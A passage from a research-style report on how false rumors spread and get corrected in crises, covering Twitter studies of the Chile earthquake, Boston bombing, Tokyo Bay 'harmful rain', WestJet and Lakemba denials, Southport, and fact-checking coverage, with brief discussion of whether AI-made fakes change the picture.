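| Premise | Does it depend on older AI? |
|---|---|
| People's attention is limited | No. Better AI does not add hours to the day, though fakes could take a larger share of them. |
| People who want misinformation can already find it | No. It depends on ordinary conditions, and a crisis can break it. |
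| Tailoring adds little | Partly. Models now know more about their users, but the gain stayed under 1 point with models from 2025. |
| A forger can do the same without AI for a few hundred dollars | Partly. It holds for one picture, but not for thousands of videos or for accounts that answer people back. |
| AI is no more persuasive than people | Yes, and newer models have overturned it for conversations. |
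| AI does not make it cheaper to reach people | Yes. Agents that run accounts and win followers could change this, but nobody has shown how large an audience they gain. |
| AI fakes are a small share of misinformation | Yes. The 2024 counts reflect the tools of 2024. |

There are early signs of change in the last row. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) covers 112 items made or altered with AI that people saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated posts were over-represented among the misleading posts on X that drew the most engagement.

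The premise about reaching people matters most for the swarm argument. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the idea that chatbots might befriend people on social media and later feed them falsehoods, calling it "entirely speculative". Schroeder and colleagues now expect swarms to do much the same. The stealth experiment is some evidence against their argument, since its participants barely changed their views even though they had grown used to the assistant.

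### Low exposure and working corrections are different claims

The claims that few people see AI fakes and that corrections work both suggest that the public will be fine, but people can easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for the other. Suppose that in a country of 10 million people, a quarter of those who see a false claim believe it.

| | Few see it, nobody corrects it | Most see it, correction works well |
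|---|---|---|
| People who see the claim | 100,000 | 6,000,000 |
| People who believe it at first | 25,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Share of believers whom a correction persuades | None | 80 percent |
| People who still believe it | 25,000 | 300,000 |

Correction fails completely in the left-hand column, yet far fewer people are misled, so a low number of believers is not evidence that correction works. If a disaster then leads 6 million people to see the same claim and correction still fails, the number of believers rises to 1.5 million.

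Low exposure can also hide serious harm. The Sydney man whose photograph circulated as that of a Bondi gunman was in danger even if relatively few people believed it.

The two claims affect each other. Simon, Altay and Mercier credit journalists and fact-checkers with helping to keep misinformation rare in wealthy democracies, so if those groups weakened, people could eventually see more of it. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, worries less about persuasive chatbots than about governments and news organizations losing the public's trust through careless use of AI. If they did, their corrections would carry less weight, even if AI fakes stayed rare.

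### Five questions that divide the two sides

1. How quickly does correction come? The skeptics' studies mostly measured exposure and opinion, so they offer little evidence on speed, which matters most just before a vote or during an evacuation.
2. Who provides it? Skeptics tend to credit journalists, fact-checkers and the institutions behind them. The self-correcting crowd hypothesis credits ordinary users, who can respond sooner but are easier to impersonate.
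3. Does it change minds? The skeptics' case is awkward here. If people resist persuasion as strongly as Simon and Altay argue, they may resist corrections too, although Simon and Altay cite research in which fact-checks reliably reduced mistaken beliefs.
4. Do AI fakes differ from older ones? Kapoor and Narayanan see them as a cheaper version of an old trick. Rini and others expect realism and volume to make them harder to answer. If AI fakes spread further than miscaptioned footage, or take longer to debunk, the skeptics are wrong on this point.
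5. Can AI disable the correctors? Simon and Altay reply that platforms often detect large influence operations, and that people may turn to sources they already trust. The 2024 counts of fakes barely test this, because a swarm can do its damage without a single fake video.

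## How fast false rumors spread and how soon they are corrected

Whether correctors can keep up depends partly on how much time they have. Researchers have timed rumors and corrections during several emergencies, nearly always on Twitter and before generative AI could make convincing fakes. The first denial often came within an hour or two, but the denial that settled the matter could take most of a day.

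### Chile and Boston

Much of the optimism that crowds correct themselves comes from one set of tweet counts from the 2010 Chile earthquake. Mendoza, Poblete and Castillo chose seven reports that proved true and seven rumors that proved false, then sorted the tweets about each by whether they affirmed, denied or questioned it. Only 4 of the 1,181 tweets about the true reports were denials. For the false rumors, Castillo and colleagues list 502 tweets that affirmed the claim and 836 that denied it. The blog iRevolutions wrote that about half of the tweets about the false rumors denied them, and later researchers usually quote a ratio of affirmations to denials of about 1:1.

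In *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, Starbird, Maddock and colleagues counted tweets about three false rumors that followed the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. One began when NBC News reported that an eight-year-old spectator had died. A Twitter user assumed that the child was a girl who had been running, and minutes later someone else attached a picture of a girl in a race. Another blamed the attack on Navy SEALs or security contractors working for the US government. The third named Sunil Tripathi, a missing student, as one of the bombers, though he had died weeks before the attack.

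| False rumor | Tweets repeating it | Tweets denying it | Repeats per denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile: tsunami warning in Valparaíso | 45 | 605 | 0.07 |
| Chile: Villarrica volcano active | 55 | 79 | 0.7 |
| Chile: ship *Huáscar* missing | 54 | 66 | 0.8 |
| Chile: footballer's cousin among the victims | 44 | 34 | 1.3 |
| Chile: water tower broken in Rancagua | 62 | 38 | 1.6 |
| Chile: death of the singer Ricardo Arjona | 24 | 12 | 2 |
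| Chile: looting in parts of Santiago | 218 | 2 | 109 |
| Boston: student named as a bomber | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 |
| Boston: government plot | 3,793 | 212 | 18 |
| Boston: girl killed while running | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 |

The ratio of repeats to denials varied more among the Chilean rumors than between Chile and Boston. The Valparaíso rumor accounted for 605 of the 836 denials, and users repeated the other false claims, taken together, twice as often as they denied them. The looting rumor had more repeats per denial than any Boston rumor. The median Chilean rumor had 1.3 repeats per denial, so "about 1:1" is a fair description of a typical case there, but it doesn't reliably predict the ratio for another rumor.

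The Chile team also discarded identical retweets, while the Boston team counted them. If users retweet rumors more than denials, the Boston method will give higher ratios of rumors to denials. The 93,353 tweets that matched the search for the girl rumor contained 3,275 distinct messages, an average of about 28 copies each. Counting distinct messages measures how many people wrote a denial, while counting every tweet comes closer to what users saw.

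Retweets can't explain the whole gap, though. The search for the government-plot rumor returned 4,525 tweets, of which 1,996 were distinct. At most 212 of those were corrections and at most 520 were unrelated or unclear, so at least 1,264 distinct tweets repeated the claim, or about six for each correction.

Another possible explanation is that Chileans could check more of the claims themselves. Residents can see whether a water tower is standing, while only investigators knew who had bombed the marathon. Neither team tested this, and the looting rumor counts against it, since people in Santiago could have looked outside and almost none posted a denial. The audience may also matter, as Starbird and colleagues thought that users who criticized the government-plot rumor were talking separately from those who believed it. That rumor returned even after police had identified the bombers.

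Both teams probably undercounted denials because they found tweets by searching for keywords, which would have missed a reply that said only "this is fake."

The Boston tweets also show how suddenly a rumor can spread. For six hours on the night of April 18, users posted one to three tweets per minute linking Tripathi to the bombing. Then two users wrote, wrongly, that the police had named him, and between 2:40 and 3:00 a.m. the volume jumped from 40 tweets in ten minutes to 4,690. Corrections were already overtaking the rumor when the FBI named the real suspects shortly before 6:40 a.m., about four hours after the jump, and the rumor was almost gone a few hours later.

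### Two hours for true rumors, fourteen for false ones

For *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2015), Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues worked with journalists who followed nine news stories, including the 2014 siege of a Sydney café and the Charlie Hebdo shooting in Paris. Four of the nine were specific rumors the journalists had already spotted. For the other five, they collected whatever rumors arose. The researchers then drew a random sample of 330 threads, each made up of a tweet about a rumor and the replies to it. Of these, 159 were about claims that proved true, 68 were about claims that proved false, and 103 were about claims that were never settled. Where possible, the journalists also marked the tweet they judged to have settled the claim.

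The median true rumor took about 2 hours to settle, while the median false rumor took more than 14 hours. The researchers suggest this is because disproving a claim is harder than confirming it. One witness can confirm that there was a second gunman, for example, but police may have to search a whole district before they can say there wasn't.

The journalists found a deciding tweet for only about 130 of the 227 threads on claims that proved true or false. The missing cases could move the medians either way, because in some of them people may have learned the truth elsewhere before anyone tweeted it, and in others the claim may have stayed open for weeks. The sample is also effectively smaller than 130, because these threads cover just 41 stories and threads about the same story share the same answer.

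While a rumor was still unsettled, users retweeted posts supporting it in a burst that faded in under 20 minutes. They retweeted denials least, whether right or wrong. Supporting replies also generally outnumbered denials, except after someone had debunked a false rumor. Zubiaga and colleagues also cite a study of the 2011 riots in England that reached conclusions similar to those from Chile but found that correction could be slow to take effect.

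A correction that takes 14 hours can still be useful, because although retweeting of a single tweet lasts 20 minutes, a rumor can last much longer as people keep restating it. In *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures*, Maddock, Starbird and colleagues followed a fourth Boston rumor, which claimed that a woman had died in the race just before her boyfriend could propose. New wordings caused new peaks, as did a real *Boston Globe* photograph of a man comforting an injured woman, which users presented as the couple. Someone corrected the account of the photograph hours before the peak, and about 13 percent of all tweets on the rumor were corrections, but 90 percent of the sharing still took more than two days.

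### The "harmful rain" over Tokyo Bay

*Rumor Diffusion and Convergence during the 3.11 Earthquake* (Takayasu, Sato and colleagues, 2015) examines the largest of more than 30 false rumors from the earthquake that struck Japan on March 11, 2011. The study used all 179 million Japanese-language tweets from the six days that began that morning, an unusually complete record without the gaps in the Boston researchers' data.

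- **March 11, 15:15.** Half an hour after the earthquake, a tank of liquefied petroleum gas falls at an oil company on the eastern shore of Tokyo Bay, and the leaking gas catches fire. Explosions begin at 17:04.
- **About 18:00.** Several users warn, at almost the same time, that harmful chemicals may fall with the rain. They tell people nearby to carry umbrellas and raincoats.
- **19:30.** Someone posts the first tweet saying clearly that the claim is false. Tweets repeating the rumor keep growing much faster than corrections.
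- **March 12, early afternoon.** Roughly as many users are correcting the rumor as repeating it.
- **About 15:00.** The city hall of Urayasu, near the tanks, announces on its website that the claim has no scientific basis, and tweets to its 15,000 or so followers that the city's fire department has confirmed this.
- **That evening.** The rumor almost disappears.

The first correction came 90 minutes after the rumor, and the one that seems to have settled the matter, from the city hall, came after about 21 hours. Users retweeted the city hall's message 21,204 times, ten times as often as the most popular tweet spreading the rumor. In the end, 40,448 tweets had repeated the rumor and 65,830 had corrected it, or 0.6 repeats per correction, the same as the combined figure for Chile. For most of the first day, however, the rumor was ahead, so the totals alone make the crowd's response look better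 than it was. Only 15.7 percent of the users who had spread the rumor ever posted a correction, though others may have deleted their tweets.

The timing suggests that city hall ended the rumor but doesn't prove it. Corrections were already catching up with the rumor before the announcement. The warning was also about rain that might fall "soon", so it was out of date by the next afternoon.

### Simulating an earlier denial

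Takayasu and colleagues wanted to know what would have happened if the city hall had acted sooner. They adapted a standard model of epidemics, in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered, and simulated a million Twitter users. Each user is in one of three states:

- **Ground:** the user has not come across the rumor.
- **Excited:** the user believes the rumor and repeats it in 2 to 3 percent of tweets.
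- **Final:** the user knows the rumor is false and does not repeat it.

Every minute, each user has some chance of changing state. The chances depend on R, the share of all tweets at that moment that repeat the rumor, and C, the share that correct it.

| Change of state | Symbol | What determines the chance per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Ground to Excited (starts to believe) | α | A multiple of R, sometimes plus a constant |
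| Excited to Final (stops believing) | β | A constant, sometimes plus a multiple of C |
| Ground to Final (hears the correction first) | ρ | A multiple of C |

For most of the time before noon on March 12, the multiple for α was 0.35. At that value, if 1 percent of tweets repeat the rumor, a Ground user has a 0.35 percent chance of starting to believe it in any minute, or about 19 percent over an hour. The model also gives an estimate of how many people believe the rumor at any time. If 0.25 percent of all tweets repeat it, and believers repeat it in 2.5 percent of their tweets, then a tenth of users must believe it. Nobody surveyed those users, so there is no way to check the estimate.

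When the researchers moved the corrections two hours earlier, to about 13:00, the rumor's afternoon peak was clearly smaller and fewer users repeated the claim. They showed this on a graph but did not say how many tweets were averted.

To fit the model, the paper divides the episode by hand into seven time windows, at points where the curve visibly changed, and estimates the model's numbers separately for each. The multiple for α rose from 0.35 to 0.79 for about 80 minutes late on March 11, and to 1.1 from noon the next day. The paper also adds terms for particular spikes, including one that it attributes to news of the explosion. With that much freedom, a model can follow almost any curve, so the close fit is little evidence that users really behaved this way.

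The simulated denial also depends on numbers estimated from the afternoon when users were reacting to the real one. The model has no rule for producing correction tweets, so the simulation in effect moves the real wave of corrections earlier, which assumes that people would have passed on the city hall's message just as eagerly at 13:00. A denial on the evening of March 11 would have mattered more, but the model would show no effect from it, because the fitted chances of abandoning the rumor do not depend on corrections in any window before noon on March 12. An earlier denial would very probably have prevented some sharing, but the simulation is a poor guide to how much.

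Murayama, Wakamiya and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the spread of fake news on Twitter*, assumed that a false story spreads first as ordinary news and then, after a "correction time", as a story about a falsehood. For each story, they fitted seven parameters, including the correction time, to the tweets from the first half of the observation period, then predicted the number of tweets in the second half. Across 25 false stories, 19 of them from the 2011 disaster in Japan, their predictions had mean errors 32 to 42 percent smaller than those of a similar model with only one wave of spread.

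The median correction time was 32 hours for the American stories and 37 hours for the Japanese ones. These times are longer than Zubiaga's 14 hours partly because they mark a different event, when users in general realized the stories were false. The method also favors longer times because it excludes stories with less than 36 hours of tweets and cannot place the correction in the first tenth of the period it examines.

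### Whether falsehood travels faster

Corrections also have to spread, so it matters whether true claims generally travel more slowly than false ones. The best-known evidence is *The spread of true and false news online*, the Twitter study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral that Chesney and Citron cited. Its 126,000 items are cascades, or unbroken chains of retweets from a single tweet, so one story can account for many of them. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 percent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000.

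The gap was widest for politics and smaller for terrorism and natural disasters, and disasters were the smallest category. The sample consists of claims that fact-checking sites had investigated, so its true stories are ones that somebody had doubted. It would not include an undisputed report that a river has flooded. To test for this bias, the researchers had three students check a second set of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking site had covered, and the results were nearly identical. But neither set compares the spread of a rumor with the spread of its own correction, which is the comparison a city hall needs.

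Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false stories spread through longer chains from person to person than true ones. Larger cascades tend to have longer chains anyway, so Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalyzed the same data by comparing true and false cascades of the same size. The differences in pattern almost vanished. Stanford News (2021) explains that if a true story and a false one both reached 100 people, nobody could tell them apart from the way they had spread. A platform that attached warnings to stories with long chains of sharers would therefore put them on popular true stories as well.

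In the reanalysis, false stories are still shared more than true ones. Juul and Ugander think this is because false stories are more infectious, meaning that each person who shares one leads more others to share it. A small difference in infectiousness can have a large effect on a rumor's size. If each sharer brings in 0.8 others on average, one post leads to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 posts in total, and at 0.9 the total is 10. A correction that makes people only slightly less willing to share can therefore halve a rumor's eventual size if it comes early.

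*Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) examined individual retweets while holding cascade size fixed. False rumors still drew more retweets than true ones, but their advantage shrank as they aged. This somewhat supports the idea that crowds gradually recognize false rumors, although people may also lose interest in them sooner than in true ones.

### How much a correction can still prevent

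A simple formula shows the trade-off between speed and strength. Let F(T) be the fraction of a rumor's total sharing that would have happened by time T if nobody had corrected it. Suppose that a correction at time T cuts the remaining sharing by a fraction e. The fraction of all sharing that it averts is then

e × (1 − F(T)).

In a hypothetical comparison of two rumors, sharing of the slow one halves every 16 hours, so about 10 percent of its shares are still to come after 53 hours, much like the Boston proposal rumor. Sharing of the fast one halves every 2 hours. An official denial cuts later sharing by 80 percent, and a denial from a bystander with few followers cuts it by 5 percent.

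| Correction | Slow rumor: sharing averted | Fast rumor: sharing averted |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander after 90 minutes | 5 percent | 3 percent |
| Official after 90 minutes | 75 percent | 48 percent |
| Official after 14 hours | 44 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Official after 21 hours | 32 percent | Less than 0.1 percent |

For the slow rumor, the official who corrects it after 21 hours still does far more good than the bystander who corrects it after 90 minutes, which resembles what happened in Urayasu. The bystander does more good against the fast rumor, even with one-sixteenth of the official's influence.

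The formula also shows when waiting for better evidence is worthwhile. For the slow rumor, 94 percent of the sharing is still to come at 90 minutes, and 40 percent at 21 hours. An official who waits until 21 hours will therefore avert more sharing only if the later statement is at least 2.3 times as effective as the early one would have been. That is possible if the early statement would have been vague and the later one can cite the fire department. For the fast rumor, waiting that long almost never averts more sharing.

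Backlogs have the same effect as slow evidence. If AI fakes put a fact-checking desk three and a half days behind, even a perfect correction of the slow rumor prevents less than 3 percent of its sharing. For the fast rumor, a delay of a few hours already removes most of the benefit of a correction, so a longer backlog makes little further difference.

F(T) is hard to measure because the formula requires the curve a rumor would have followed without corrections, and researchers see only the curve with them. If an early denial suppressed later tweets, the rumor will look nearly finished when it wasn't, and researchers will underestimate the denial's effect. The number e also varies. It may have been close to zero for people who believed the Boston bombing was a government plot, since even naming the real bombers did not stop that rumor. The formula also counts shares, though a single believer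 who drives toward a supposed shelter may matter more than a hundred retweets.

### From old tweets to video feeds and private chats

Twitter was unusually easy to study because most posts were public and, until 2023, researchers could collect many of them for free. Findings about how long it takes to establish the facts should hold on other platforms, because a fire department takes just as long to investigate a chemical scare whichever app people read about it on. Findings about sharing are less likely to apply elsewhere.

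Even on Twitter, shares were an imperfect record of who saw a post. The platform's data also don't show which copy a user saw before sharing it, so researchers have to infer the chain of shares, and measures such as the length of a cascade depend on those inferences. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) found that reconstructing the chains on Twitter and Bluesky significantly changed which users appeared influential. Nobody has a record of the true chains to check the reconstructions against.

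On a video feed such as TikTok's, software chooses much of what people see, so a clip can reach a huge audience with few shares, and F(T) for views may differ greatly from F(T) for shares. If the software favors whatever people are watching at that moment, most viewers could see a false clip before anyone has checked it. A late correction could prevent more of the views if the software brings the clip back days later. Old Twitter data can't show which happens more often. The researchers' methods don't transfer easily either, because a keyword search for "girl" and "running" will not find a claim spoken aloud in a video.

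Rumors in private groups on services such as WhatsApp are even harder to measure. Outsiders can't see when a rumor entered a group, whether anyone disputed it or how the others replied, so they can't compute the lag or the ratio. A nurse might correct a relative's message within seconds, or a false warning might circulate unchallenged for a week. A public denial like Urayasu's reaches such a group only if a member sees it and shares it there.

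## Who corrects false rumors in a crisis

Bystanders write most of the corrections in a crisis, but in a short emergency the correction that spreads usually comes from an official account. Hunt and colleagues counted denials of the 2017 rumor that hurricane shelters were checking immigration status. During Hurricane Harvey, accounts that Twitter had not verified wrote 1,223 of the 1,440 distinct denials but drew less than 1 percent of the retweets, while nine government accounts drew 90 percent. During Hurricane Irma, five government accounts drew 86 percent. Most of those retweets went to one post from FEMA, the federal disaster agency, that linked to a general page about rumors and did not mention immigration checks.

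*Social Correction on Social Media* (2025) cites a study of COVID-19 misinformation on Twitter in which ordinary users wrote 96 percent of the corrections and received more attention for them than professional fact-checkers did.

| Corrector | What they can add | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Bystanders | Speed, numbers and sometimes a view of the scene | Small audiences, and often no way to check |
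| The organization the rumor concerns | Direct knowledge of the facts | Nobody on duty, or an obvious interest in denying the claim |
| Police and other officials | Access to investigators and a large audience | Caution, legal limits and public distrust |
| Journalists | Contacts among both officials and residents | Many have already repeated the rumor |

### Why most bystanders stay silent

Starbird at first expected to tell a positive story about users correcting one another, but the first few studies ended that hope, according to a profile from the Rainforest Journalism Fund. In *Political rumoring on Twitter during the 2012 US presidential election*, Shin, Jian and colleagues (2016) followed 330,538 rumor tweets and likewise concluded that Twitter users seldom corrected one another.

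The engineers Bairong Wang and Jun Zhuang studied how individual Twitter users responded to two false rumors from the Boston bombing and two from Hurricane Sandy in 2012, including a claim that the New York Stock Exchange had flooded. According to the University at Buffalo's *During disasters, active Twitter users likely to spread falsehoods* (2018), 86 to 91 percent of the users who reacted spread the rumor, 5 to 9 percent asked whether it was true, and 1 to 9 percent expressed doubt. After others had debunked the rumors, fewer than a tenth of the users who had spread them deleted their posts, and fewer than a fifth posted a clarification. Hunt and colleagues, restating this result, write that 78 to 97 percent did neither.

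These figures leave out everyone who saw the rumor, doubted it and said nothing, even though their silence slowed its spread. Zhuang acknowledged that there may have been many such people. A survey in the American Press Institute's *How false information spreads and gets corrected on Twitter* supports this. It found that 64 percent of people who got news on Twitter had come across a tweet they later found to be false, but only 16 percent said they had ever passed one on. People may forget or hide their mistakes, so the share who passed one on is probably higher.

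Survey respondents also reported how they had learned that a tweet was false, and they could give several answers. Sixty-two percent had learned it from a source outside Twitter, 59 percent from someone else's tweet, and 43 percent from a later tweet by the original source. Counts of tweets therefore miss much of the correction Twitter users receive.

For *A Closer Look at the Self-Correcting Crowd* (2017), Arif, Robinson and colleagues interviewed users about why they had corrected other people or themselves. Starbird, who worked on the study, reported that whether and how people correct depends on the audience they imagine. Users may feel an obligation to correct a rumor if they picture friends reading, but leave it to somebody else if they picture a crowd of strangers. Users also have to choose how to handle their own mistakes. Deleting a false post is discreet and stops further sharing,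 but doesn't inform earlier readers. Posting a correction informs them but causes some embarrassment.

In the 2020 dissertation *Troubling Matters*, Arif treats both journalists and ordinary users as well-intentioned people who pass on falsehoods while trying to make sense of events. Arif argues for tools that support their skill without making them passive.

Some crowds correct false rumors quickly. When a false report of the death of Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, spread on Twitter, corrections went viral the same day. Chua, Cheah and colleagues (2016) found in *Collective rumor correction on the death hoax of a political figure* that the corrections were clear and unemotional and cited credible sources. The finding about sources is partly circular, because the researchers defined a correction as a statement that readers could verify with a credible source.

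### Two official denials, minute by minute

Official denials reach more people, but it is hard to tell whether they stop rumors or arrive when rumors are already dying. *Keeping Up with the Tweet-dashians*, a 2016 study by Andrews, Fichet and colleagues, examined two cases in enough detail to raise that question.

On January 10, 2015, a flight-tracking website showed a WestJet flight from Vancouver to Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, transmitting 7500, the code for a hijacking. The website's ground equipment was probably at fault.

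- **4:13 p.m.** A Twitter user posts a picture of the code.
- **4:18.** The tracking service Flightradar24 tells about 180,000 followers that the code means a hijacking, but adds that it may be a mistake.
- **4:45.** Users are repeating the hijacking claim about 400 times a minute. Denials run at fewer than 10 a minute.
- **4:53.** WestJet posts two denials, one of which cites air traffic control.
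- **4:55.** Denials pass 500 a minute, most of them retweets of the airline. Affirmations are falling and do not recover.

The timing is consistent with WestJet having stopped the rumor, and several accounts that had spread it corrected themselves only after the airline denied it. But posts affirming the rumor peaked shortly after 4:45, so the slow decline may have begun before the airline's posts. The plane was also about to land, which would have settled the question anyway. The denial probably ended the rumor sooner, though nobody can say by how much.

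The other rumor arose on December 15, 2014, while a gunman was holding hostages in a Sydney café. The radio host Ray Hadley reported that police were raiding homes in Lakemba, a suburb with many Muslim residents. The source may have been a scheduled tour of the local mosque by 20 police officers.

- **11:29 a.m.** The first tweet cites Hadley. Sharing takes off a quarter of an hour later.
- **12:19 p.m.** Mo Taha, a reporter for Australia's ABC, tweets that police and community sources deny any raids.
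- **12:21.** Affirmations and denials are level at 13 a minute. Affirmations then decline.
- **12:30 to 12:45.** Both stay below four a minute.
- **12:50.** The Australian Federal Police deny the raids. A minute later there are 62 tweets about the rumor, all of them denials.

The police denial cannot have ended this rumor, which had already mostly faded. It may have prevented a revival, since affirmations never again rose above two a minute. Taha's tweet is more likely to have caused the decline, but users retweeted it only 51 times. The rumor may have faded on its own. In a study of political claims published by the American Press Institute (2015), the volume of tweets tended to level off quickly whether or not corrections were responsible.

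Lakemba also shows that the misinformation-to-correction ratio can overstate how much a crowd corrects itself. Users affirmed the rumor 493 times and denied it 736 times, but 412 of those denials were retweets of the police, posted after the rumor had nearly died. Without them, affirmations outnumbered denials by three to two.

Andrews and colleagues chose these two rumors from a larger collection partly because an official account had started or boosted a fast, strong correction to each. The cases therefore show that official denials can spread widely, but not how often they do. WestJet's correction was the fastest and most effective the team had seen.

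A larger study, *Know It to Defeat It* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), covers more rumors in less detail. It collected posts about 408 COVID-19 health rumors on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Individuals made up 87 percent of the users who debunked a rumor. On average, they did so 10 days after the rumor first appeared, about three days sooner than government accounts. Government accounts tended to wait and then copy a post, often from state media.

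The researchers then compared how often discussion of a rumor fell after a denial with how often it fell after any other post about the rumor. Discussion fell more often after denials from governments and organizations over every period examined, from a minute to several weeks. Individuals' denials also had an advantage, but it disappeared after about 18 hours. Timing may explain part of the difference. If governments speak later, more of the rumors they deny are already fading, and discussion would fall no matter who posted. Yang and colleagues also caution that their data cannot establish causes, and that people elsewhere may not trust government as Chinese users do.

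### A few accounts drive both sides

In both Twitter cases, a few accounts produced most of the affirmations and denials. Five tweets from five different accounts generated about two thirds of the Lakemba affirmations, and four tweets generated 71 percent of the denials. For WestJet, five accounts supplied 56 percent of the affirmations. Three of those accounts and two others supplied 54 percent of the denials.

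Established newsrooms were among the main spreaders of the Sydney rumor. Retweets of local television news accounts made up 47 percent of the posts affirming it, and of those outlets only 9 News later corrected the claim. The WestJet rumor spread mainly through flight trackers and "breaking news" accounts, which can look like newsrooms without checking what they post. Mainstream outlets did little to spread that rumor and accounted for about a tenth of the denials.

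Four of the most retweeted accounts spread a rumor and later denied it. Andrews and colleagues report that the denials got about half as many retweets as the original claims, but their counts show a wider gap.

| Account | Retweets of its claim | Retweets of its denial | Denial as a share of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 News Sydney | 62 | 32 | 52 percent |
| Airlive | 686 | 316 | 46 percent |
| Flightradar24 | 554 | 207 | 37 percent |
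| PzFeed | 1,906 | 385 | 20 percent |
| All four | 3,208 | 940 | 29 percent |

These accounts corrected themselves after the official denial, so users who wanted to pass on the truth could retweet the airline or the police instead. WestJet's posts drew 2,802 retweets. The gap therefore doesn't prove that people prefer falsehoods.

The concentration helps a corrector who acts quickly, because reaching five accounts is easier than reaching thousands. It also makes a convincing impersonation of an official account dangerous.

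### What official correction requires

Organizations need someone on duty to correct false rumors. WestJet's Twitter profile listed weekend hours of 10 a.m. to 4 p.m., and a false rumor of a hijacking began 13 minutes after closing time. An employee named Darren happened to notice it at home about 20 minutes later. The airline had a crisis plan for a hijacking but none for a false report of one. It has since approved about 100 tweets in advance so that staff can respond without waiting for a manager.

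The official also has to know enough of the facts. When Darren's team was ready to post, it was nearly sure the code was an error, but the plane was in its final descent and nobody could contact the crew. The team debated whether to respond with "almost confirmed information" or wait five minutes, and chose to post. At 400 tweets a minute, waiting would have allowed some 2,000 more repetitions of the claim.

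After a freight train derailed at Wetteren in May 2013 and released a toxic cloud, Belgian authorities held back information because they did not think it was certain enough to publish. Without it, residents posted inaccurate and alarming accounts online. Waiting is sometimes right, but officials can still say what they know, what they don't know and when they will speak next.

Finally, people have to trust the source. During Hurricane Harvey, Immigration and Customs Enforcement wrote that "routine non-criminal" enforcement would not take place at shelters, which left open whether other kinds would. It dropped the qualification two days later. Even with clearer wording, the message came from the agency that undocumented immigrants had most reason to fear. The City of Houston's flat denial, in English and Spanish, drew 102,886 retweets, although retweets don't show whether the people most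 at risk believed it.

### Southport: facts the police could not publish

On July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in northwest England. Social media users soon gave the attacker an invented name, Ali Al-Shakati, and called him an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. The police knew who he was, but his age and the rules protecting a fair trial limited what they could release. They said that day that he was born in Cardiff, and the next day that the name was wrong. That evening, rioters attacked police officers and a mosque in Southport.

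On August 1 a judge allowed the press to name the suspect, Axel Rudakubana. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee concluded in 2025 that the lack of published information had allowed misinformation to grow. It also found that prosecutors had given the police inconsistent advice about whether they could disclose his religion.

The information vacuum explains only part of what happened. The police contradicted the asylum story within hours, and riots continued in other towns for days after the press published the suspect's real name. Many rioters were angry about immigration before the attack, and the suspect's identity may have been a pretext. An earlier and fuller statement might have kept some people at home, but it would not have removed that anger.

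The same police force released information faster in May 2025, when a driver struck crowds at Liverpool Football Club's victory parade. Within hours, it announced that it had arrested a 53-year-old white British man, and no riots followed. The comparison is suggestive at best, because this time the facts about the suspect were of no use to anti-immigration agitators.

### When officials deny something true

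Official denials do harm when the rumor is true. On December 30, 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private chat about patients with what appeared to be SARS. Two days later the city's police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumors, and on January 3 officers made Li sign a reprimand for making false statements. The disease was COVID-19, which is caused by a close relative of the SARS virus. Li caught it and died in February. The police withdrew the reprimand the following month.

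Research on official correction mostly leaves out cases where the denial is wrong. Yang and colleagues removed claims that fact-checking sites had found to be true, and Andrews and colleagues chose two false rumors to study. These studies can therefore estimate the effect of a correct denial, but not the harm done by a mistaken one. Giving the evidence along with the verdict is one partial safeguard. WestJet's tweet named air traffic control as its source, so a skeptical reader knew whom to ask.

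### Losses since 2025 that have nothing to do with AI

The U.S. government has cut back some of its work tracking and answering rumors for political reasons. In an executive order signed on January 20, 2025, President Trump accused the previous administration of censoring Americans under the guise of combating misinformation. In February the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA, which had published an election "rumor control" page in 2020, put on leave staff who had worked on election misinformation. In April the State Department closed its remaining office for countering foreign disinformation.

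University teams that analyzed rumors as they spread have lost support too. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had tracked election rumors with the University of Washington, largely wound down in 2024 after lawsuits and a congressional investigation. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began canceling grants for misinformation research. The foundation had helped pay for the WestJet and Lakemba study and in 2018 had awarded Zhuang $392,000 for further work on disaster rumors.

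Most of these cuts fell on teams that worked on elections and foreign influence. Airlines, city halls and local police forces can issue denials without those teams, so the direct effect on disaster rumors may be small. The cuts do more harm to measurement, because fewer researchers are collecting the data that would reveal a change. The cuts also complicate the test of the content model, because if correction lags in the United States lengthen after 2025, AI fakes will be only one possible cause.

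## Fact-checkers and crowd-written notes

Professional fact-checkers and the volunteers who write Community Notes look for false claims to correct, so they do not depend on someone who knows the truth happening to see a rumor. Both groups still leave most false claims uncorrected, and their corrections usually come after most of the sharing has happened.

### What fact-checkers missed in the 2022 midterms

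Many studies of fact-checking start from the fact-checkers' own archives, which leave out the claims they did not check. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, started instead with 135 false, misleading or unsupported narratives about the 2022 US midterm elections, which researchers had logged as they spread on Twitter. They searched Google for a fact-check of each narrative, as a voter might, and accepted only those from outlets that a ratings site considered unbiased and highly credible.

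They found fact-checks for 63 of the narratives, or 47 percent. Popular narratives were not much more likely to get one. How easy a claim was to check mattered more. Fact-checkers covered all 9 narratives about statistically improbable results, but only 6 of the 32 about people being kept from voting, which more often rested on someone's personal account. Many disaster rumors also rest on one person's account.

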